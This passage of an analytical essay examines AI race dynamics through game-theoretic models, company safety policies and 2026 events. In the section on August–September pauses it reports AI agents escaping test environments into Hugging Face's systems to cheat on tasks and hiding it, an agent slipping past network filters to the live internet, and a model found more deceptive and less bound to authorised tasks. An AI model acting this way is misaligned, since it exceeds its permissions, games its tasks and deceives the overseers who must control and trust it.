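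More teams also make the race more dangerous when everyone knows everyone's capability. If the capabilities of n teams are drawn at random, the average gap between the best two is 1/(n + 1), so when there are many teams, the second-best is usually close behind the leader. At an enmity of 1, the risk is 83% with five teams, compared with 67% with two. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. They also suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

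Supporters and critics of unilateral plans can both appeal to the formula s = Δ/e. Supporters can say that a longer lead allows more safety, and that a leader whose gap is at least as large as the enmity can take every precaution. This is a mathematical version of Aschenbrenner's argument that a leader can "cash in" part of its lead. Critics can reply that a plan to dominate also raises enmity, because it gives the losers more to lose. If such a plan widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The gap would have to double to keep safety at 0.4. The model doesn't show which effect is larger in practice, because the gap and the enmity are both fixed inputs and no team can invest to become more capable.

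Offers to share the benefits of AI would have the opposite effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model and gives a formula for a team's expected utility before it knows how capable it will be. With two teams, this is about 0.17 at an enmity of 1 and 0.44 at an enmity of 0.5, so both teams are much better off when each minds the other's victory less. This supports the part of Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's proposals that offers rivals a share, as long as the rivals believe the offer.

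A wider gap between the leader and the laggard can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier work by Stafford and others, in which a wider gap lowered the risk when enmity was low but raised it when enmity was high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which studies when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe, helps explain this. In its model, a very hostile and capable laggard may use a risky technology while it is still behind, whereas one that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does so only if it catches up with the leader. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the laggard never gets to build anything, so it can't cause a disaster out of desperation.

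### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all the teams choose the same safety level. Lowering safety slightly makes a team a little more likely to win but also makes winning riskier. These effects balance when safety is μ/(en), where μ is the highest possible capability (1 in the examples above). If μ/(en) is more than 1, teams choose the maximum safety level of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, and weak teams take risks.

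The larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. The table gives the chances of disaster calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
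| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. The two right-hand columns differ because the danger comes from different situations. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone knows everything, the winner takes big risks whenever the second team is close behind, however strong they both are. As skill matters more, both situations become rarer, but close finishes do so more slowly.

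Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more the teams know, but their results are more mixed. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, learning the rival's capability lowers the risk, because the teams often discover that they are too far apart in capability for racing to be worthwhile.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the effect of knowing a rival's capability also depends on luck. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. In theirs, a higher score only improves a state's chances, and a race is more decisive when a small lead improves them more. Knowing the rival's capability made highly decisive races more dangerous and less decisive races safer. In one of their examples, the effect reverses at the level of decisiveness where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

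Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases, which they chose to fit the theory, so the cases do not test it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly, and America hurried to catch up after learning that it was close behind. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival sped up in response. Openness can also matter for reasons left out of models in which companies only choose a level of safety once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can stop at any time, and finds that they take the technology further into danger when they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped.

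### Competition for limited resources

In these models, each team chooses its level of safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies must divide limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance that AGI brings catastrophe, but delays its arrival.

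When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry as a whole spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. If there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

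Suppose a company would gain 100 from building AGI safely, lose 200 in a catastrophe, and get nothing if a competitor built AGI safely. If the companies are in such a hurry that AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, winning the race is worth −50 on average. The company would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a competitor is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −100, so the company joins the race. This could explain why some company leaders warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. It also means their investment is weak evidence that they think the race is a good idea.

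Extra computing power always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety also depends on the number of companies. It makes AGI safer when there are few companies, because they put enough of it into safety, but more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if only a few companies were competing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, believable commitments to go slowly and a cautious public project can all help in some conditions. A public project helps partly because private companies respond by being more careful.

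That counts in favour of a government project only if the project puts safety before speed. The Manhattan Project-style programme that the congressional commission recommended in 2024 was intended to prioritise speed.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

These results don't measure how much competition speeds companies up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) tries to estimate this.

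The model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each spend a fixed 5% of their computing power on safety research and decide how much to spend on making their models more capable. Knowledge about safety builds up over time, so a company that advances more slowly knows more when it reaches the dangerous stages. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. One company wins a commercial prize, and a head start improves a company's odds but doesn't guarantee a win.

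Gan measures the benefit of arriving one month later as roughly the percentage by which the delay would raise everyone's chance of getting through the period safely. The industry as a whole loses little by waiting. Somebody still wins the prize, so the only loss is a month's interest on future profits, which Gan puts at 0.25%. A common rule for all three companies would therefore slow them down until one more month improved the chance of survival by only 0.25%.

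A company deciding alone faces a different calculation. If it slows down by itself, it removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by slowing together. But it still loses the full month's interest, and it also loses some of its chance at the prize, which Gan values at 2.5% a month. It will accept the delay only if a third of the benefit is worth at least 2.75%, so the whole benefit must be about 8.3%. In general, with N companies, the benefit must reach

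N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly interest rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With that κ, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

The safety benefit that a racing company requires before it will delay by a month has three parts. Interest accounts for 0.25 percentage points, which is all the industry would require if it decided together. Another 0.5 points arise because each company counts only its own third of the danger, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5 points. The total is 8.25 points, 33 times what the industry would require.

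The next table shows what happens when one removes the contest, the neglect of shared danger, or both.

| Situation | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the danger from its own research, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| The contest ends, but each company still counts a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
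| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule would lower the risk by 69 percentage points. Ending the contest first removes 63 of those points, or 91%. But if the companies already took into account all the danger from their own research, ending the contest would account for only 39% of the reduction. The contest and the companies' failure to count all the danger reinforce each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the reduction between them. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65%.

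The benefit each company requires before it will slow down rises with the number of companies, from 5.0% with two to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. With four, each company puts all the computing power it can into research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set if each published every capability discovery immediately, because none could then get ahead. Real open-source releases fall well short of this because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read them too.

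### How far to trust the estimates

Gan presents the numbers as a scenario. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 7.5 points attributed to the prize are therefore what remains after accounting for interest and the neglect of shared danger.

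Company leaders could also behave this way because they doubt that AI is so dangerous. If racing at full speed carried only a 10% chance of catastrophe, a month's delay would improve the chance of survival by 0.63%. Interest and the neglect of shared danger already make a company demand a 0.75% improvement before it will wait a month, so it would race at full speed even with no prize for winning. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%, though these did not ask specifically about a full-speed race. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. How much of the industry's speed comes from rivalry therefore depends on how dangerous company leaders think AI is, which cannot be learned from the model.

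The result for the common rule also looks too extreme to take literally, because a research share of 0.06% is close to a complete stop. The companies still finish within six years because Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months, which makes it nearly 3,000 times larger by the end. It is hard to see who would pay for that growth if progress had almost stopped. A gentler rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months is a more plausible guide to what coordination might achieve, and it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

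Restraint by one company achieves much less. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will follow a company that commits to caution. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on how valuable the prize is compared with the rest of each company's business. If the prize is small enough, rivals respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

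### The White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, to set up an internal team to check that the controls work, to hire an outside auditor, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

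Gan concludes that the promises will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from developing advanced AI early. Making them law would not change this unless the law also limited the speed of development.

The accord could still make AI safer at a given speed. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further, but safer models make speed less dangerous, so the companies race harder and raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%. They also race harder if audits make safety research more productive, and this cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain.

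Gan may overstate this response. The companies in the model lose nothing by taking computing power away from customers, because their payoffs do not include income from customers. Real companies need that income to pay for their data centres. Even with the response, a fall of 21 percentage points would be a large benefit from an agreement that does not mention speed. But audits might not make companies spend five times as much on safety, and the accord does not require them to.

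### The assumptions behind the results

The danger in these models depends heavily on how much the winner gains from being first. In Gan's model, halving the value of a head start leads racing companies to cut research from 50% to 8% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If the original value is doubled instead, the companies go as fast as they can, and the chance rises to 81%. Developers who share Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that a narrow lead would bring little power therefore have less reason to neglect safety than the developers in most of these models.

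Dropping a model's assumption of a single winner does not always make the predicted race safer. In real races, several developers run risky tests along the way. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed the loser's carelessness to cause disasters too, their modeled race became more dangerous, because each side could rely partly on the other's precautions and so took fewer of its own.

The models also assume that safety slows a developer down. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, subtract a team's safety level from its score. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) instead models a market where safety pays for itself. One company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays for the mistake and loses some reputation. A safer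 chatbot lowers the agency's costs and helps it win business from competitors. In this model, competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may still invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit.

Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors and excludes catastrophes. An agency notices its chatbot's mistakes quickly and can measure the damage, while a company might never see a small loss of control before a large one. Competition could therefore make a developer's products more reliable while making its research on superintelligence more reckless. Safety work that also makes models more useful, such as training them to follow instructions, avoids the trade-off, but a developer still faces it when deciding whether to pause for six months to investigate a worrying result.

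Finally, most of the models assume that a disaster would harm everyone. This gives the second team another reason to undercut the leader, since it would suffer from the leader's carelessness even if it stood aside. If an accident instead ruined only the winner's project, and left the loser as well off as if the winner's AI had worked, the second team would get 1 − e by standing aside, however careless the leader was. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.7 without tempting the second team to undercut it. At an enmity of 1, limiting the harm to the winner would make no difference, because the second team would get nothing from standing aside in either case.

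*To regulate or not* (2019) assumes this kind of private risk, where disasters strike only the developers who ignored safety. That assumption suits a company whose faulty product might bankrupt it, but not superintelligence, where one developer's loss of control could kill people who had no part in the project.

### Whether people play this way

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They paired more than 300 participants. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more right away. Every unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at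 least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. But players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead.

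This fits the idea that developers are less careful when a race is close or they are behind. But the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would be more or less careful with a danger that everyone shares.

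## What competition has done to safety at AI companies

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who fell behind took more risks. Nobody can rerun the real race with different rivals, but AI companies publish policies on when they would slow down, and in 2026 some of their models broke out of test environments, which gave the companies a reason to slow down. Critics of racing expect competitors to cut precautions, while supporters of going first expect a careful leader to use part of its lead to improve safety. The policies and the companies' responses to the breakouts are evidence on both predictions.

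### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

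Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. It therefore withdrew the promise because of competition it expected, before the promise had forced it to stop.

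The policy replaces the old promise with three narrower ones. The first two apply once a company has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model. Roughly, this means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or one that doubles the pace of AI progress, probably because AI is doing the research.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
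- **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- **A competitor finds a better protection.** If Anthropic could match it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these covers a competitor that is close behind and careless, or one that Anthropic knows little about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and according to its version history, an April 2026 revision clarified that it is free to do so. But a company is always free to pause, and the old promise was meant to bind Anthropic when pausing would hurt. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes the greatest risks when a hostile rival is close behind, which is the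 situation in which Anthropic now promises least.

The gap may already matter. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Whether it must now delay anything depends largely on what it knows about its competitors.

Anthropic reasonably argues that pausing alone might achieve little, but its claim that doing so could make the world less safe is harder to support. In Gan's model, restraint by one company still made catastrophe less likely. For a pause to do harm, the careful company's continued research or influence would have to prevent more danger than stopping would. That could happen if other developers copy its safety methods, or if governments listen to it only while it is at the frontier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling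 Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises.

OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

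Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps criminals break into hospitals. A second such model adds little to the danger, so OpenAI could relax its safeguards and truthfully say that overall risk had barely changed. A third company could then reason the same way. OpenAI could reply that if criminals already have an equivalent model, withholding its own protects nobody and only sends customers to the careless company. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders would at least learn if it used the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest.

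OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

Keeping such a promise could do a great deal of good. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose rival stood aside could be as careful as it liked and still win. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough to help, and a company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors may never judge one safe enough. Also, if one of several companies stood aside, the others would still be competing. In 2026 OpenAI kept releasing models in competition with Anthropic and Google,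 although the heads of leading laboratories were warning that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight.

### Shorter tests, partial monitoring and resignations

The Decoder mentioned reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. Competition is an obvious explanation, but automation may be another. OpenAI wrote in its framework announcement that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. Such tests can shorten a review without making it less thorough. However, they check only for problems that somebody has thought of, and competition is one reason companies release new models so often.

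Anthropic has also loosened some of its rules for reasons that may have nothing to do with rivals. In October 2024 it extended the interval between its regular capability evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed work. In May 2025 it dropped the requirement that one of its security standards protect against model theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the dangers this standard addressed mostly didn't depend on theft. Both arguments may be right, but the changes also made it easier for Anthropic to move quickly.

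OpenAI's monitoring of its own models provides firmer evidence of missing precautions. Before August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all such runs with its more capable models, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs themselves. If the supply of chips is fixed, work that used to need 100 chips now needs 120, so the company gets about 17% less of it done. Any company in a race would be tempted to avoid that slowdown. But a company without rivals would also save money by monitoring less, and OpenAI may simply have misjudged which work was dangerous.

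Two resignations in autumn 2026 drew attention to the conduct of Anthropic and OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he warned of human extinction and thought neither company was acting responsibly. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Coxon thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the claim. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

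Both men knew their companies from the inside, and Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of OpenAI's safety work. But two people are a small sample, and employees who think their company is careful have no reason to resign in public. The complaints are also better evidence of how much care the companies took than of why they took so little, since a broken culture could come from pressure to beat rivals, rapid growth or bad management.

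### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the same months OpenAI stopped or slowed important work several times, although its competitors had not agreed to do the same.

Two events led to the first pause. During the summer, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin writes that they did it to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. OpenAI then tested Astra, an unreleased model, and announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so the company slowed work on Astra until the safeguards were ready, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*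 (2026).

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it described the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other Astra projects were waiting to meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for the money or months lost. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company would not charge customers for the extra monitoring.

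Astra was not delayed for long. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, by 1 September the company had concluded that the model reached the critical level, and OpenAI was preparing to release it with stronger safeguards. The company had launched Astra by 11 September, at most five weeks after the first warning.

The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, relied on the assumption that the model could not do this. OpenAI stopped that run, then all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days,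 according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI also planned a lasting change, which was to end internet access for frontier models during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI later said the pause had a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but again there is no public figure for it.

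OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters's 28 September report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Customers had to wait until November for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI has not said how much revenue it lost. Also in November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

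The two pauses total 25 days. If all progress at OpenAI had stopped for that time, METR's trend in time horizons implies that OpenAI's models could have managed tasks about 17% longer without the pauses. The true loss may be smaller, because much other work continued, or larger, because the biggest training run was on hold for longer than two weeks.

These decisions count against the strongest form of the critics' prediction, that no company in a close race will ever slow down voluntarily. In the formal models, though, competitors neglect dangers that everybody shares. An AI model that breaks into another company's computers also endangers its own developer, which can face lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. OpenAI would have had good reasons to fix its network filters even if it cared only about profit. The alignment problems in GPT-6.1 Astra would also have annoyed paying customers.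 A long pause over a danger that had not yet embarrassed anyone would be a harder test of whether companies will slow down for safety.

OpenAI also acted after incidents and bad test results, not because it had spare time. By contrast, the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were no more careful when they knew the risk was higher. An actual breach may change behaviour more than a stated probability does. That would be reassuring about dangers that begin with small accidents, but it would not help if the first serious accident were too severe to recover from.

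Anthropic did not pause training as OpenAI did. In August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. The two companies were competing and had similar accidents but responded differently, so competition evidently leaves company leaders some choice.

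### Using a lead as spare time

In arguing for "cashing in" a lead, Aschenbrenner treats it as spare time. A developer six months ahead can stop for six months and still be first, or it can slow down. If the leader has six months of work left and its rival has twelve, the leader can work at half speed and finish when the rival does. Either way, it gains up to six months for safety, which it can divide as it likes.

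OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it was well ahead of its competitors, and spent about six months testing and adjusting the model before releasing it in March 2023. The reports of shorter reviews came later, when several companies had models of similar quality. This fits the idea that companies use a lead to take precautions and cut them as the lead shrinks. But this is only one company's history, and the spread of automated testing during the same years may also explain the shorter reviews.

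A six-month lead allows six months of safety work only if, among other things, the rival does not speed up while the leader waits. A follower that copies or steals the leader's work can often move faster than the leader did. If it repeats the leader's work twice as fast, a six-month lead lasts only three months.

The developer must also be able to solve the safety problem in the time available. If researchers need nine months to find out why a model deceives its testers, a developer with a six-month lead will have to choose between losing first place and continuing with a model it doesn't understand. It may not know in advance how long the work will take. If it uses three months of its lead to fix its security, it has three months less to solve any alignment problem it finds later.

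A company that wants to pause also needs its owners to allow it. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. Investors who paid for rapid growth could lose money during a pause even if the company kept its lead. On the other hand, a pause in training can free chips for customers when computing power is short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because Astra used so much computing power.

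Finally, the leader has to know how far ahead it is. Suppose its best-known rival is three months behind, but there is a 20% chance that a secret project is only one month behind. If the leader stops for three months, it runs a 20% risk of losing first place. If it will accept no more than a 5% risk, it can stop for only one month, even though the secret project probably doesn't exist. The leader can safely stop only for as long as the smallest lead it might plausibly have, which may be much shorter than its best estimate.

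A known rival close behind more directly removes the option to pause. A leader one month ahead could have made OpenAI's two pauses and stayed ahead, but by less than a week. The available estimates suggest that the leading companies are at most a few months apart, so none could stop for long without risking first place. That may be why Altman talked to his staff in September about a pause coordinated with rival laboratories. Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which no company wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage.

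Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead puts the argument in writing and has the same weakness. Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody else is close, and a hidden project could make that evidence impossible to get. A plan to win alone would make this worse by giving rivals more reason to hide their progress. The leader might then be further ahead but able to use less of its lead to delay.

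### What might have happened without competition

A company with no rivals might still neglect safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several reasons why AI companies take too little care, and only some of them involve competition. Companies race for market share, which draws money away from safety research. That research is also expensive upfront, and competitors can use the results without paying for them. These two problems would disappear if there were only one company.

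Other causes would remain. A company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it, so it would have too little financial reason to prevent the damage whether or not it had rivals. Trout also expects young companies to have overconfident founders, and a founder who underestimates the danger would do so in a monopoly too. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the article's remedy, which is a carefully designed requirement to buy insurance.)

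Of the changes at AI companies, Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the one competition best explains. The company gave that reason, and its new promises depend explicitly on what competitors do. But it also blamed weak regulation and had found fixed lists of required controls too rigid for future models. And a company that wants to escape an inconvenient promise has a reason to blame its rivals. Mowshowitz thinks attributing the change to competitive pressure leaves a lot out but doesn't seem wrong.

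It is harder to say whether competition caused the breaches. OpenAI's agents got out because its test environments and network filters had flaws, and engineers with no competitors make such mistakes too. But a company under less pressure might have trained its models more slowly and tested the filters first, as OpenAI did after the second incident. Finding out would require records that the companies don't publish, such as how long each model was tested, who asked to shorten the testing, and whether a competitor was about to release something.

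## When states would rather race and when they would hold back

A government that thought its AI companies were taking too many risks could order them to slow down. But it would first have to guess what other governments would do, because if they let their companies carry on, slowing down might give them the lead. Two governments' choices in this position depend on how each ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or its rival races alone. A small change in that ranking can let both governments avoid a race that would otherwise be inescapable.

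### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this choice without taking a side on whether racing is wise. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at an ordinary pace and accelerating, which means putting less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one country gets AGI first, which is worth A, and coming second is worth B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which covers misuse, war and loss of control.

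Suppose being first is worth 12, being second is worth 2, and a country that holds back while its rival races has a one-in-five chance of being first. If both hold back, each can expect 7, the average of 12 and 2. A country that races alone can expect 10 (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2) minus the shared cost, and its rival can expect 4 minus that cost. In the first table, the shared cost is 1. Each cell gives country 1's payoff and then country 2's.

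| Shared cost of 1 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| Country 1 races | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 9 instead of 7 if the other holds back, and 6 instead of 3 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 6, although each would get 7 if both held back. Two mathematicians at RAND devised the game in 1950. Its name comes from a story about two suspects, questioned separately, who each do better by betraying the other.

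In the second table, the countries, the prize and the odds are the same, but the shared cost is 4.

| Shared cost of 4 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 7, 7 | 0, 6 |
| Country 1 races | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Each country does better by doing what it expects its rival to do. Holding back gets it 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and racing gets it 3 instead of 0 if the rival races. There are now two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

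The game changes when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country gains by racing while its rival holds back. Here that is 0.3 × 10, or 3. Two governments could therefore move from one game to the other without any change in technology, if their officials came to think that racing was more dangerous.

To hold back, though, states would have to believe that racing alone is dangerous. Warnings about a two-sided race wouldn't be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, each side gets 3 if both hold back, and each gets 2 if both race. Lowering the payoff of a mutual race to 1 leaves the dilemma in place, because racing alone is still better than joint restraint. They escape it only by also lowering the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, reasoning that the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Racing alone is then only as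 good as joint restraint, so a slightly higher payoff for the lone racer would bring the dilemma back.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They start from two beliefs that people who favour racing already hold:

1. The first state to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.
2. States are rational, understand this, and put their own survival first.

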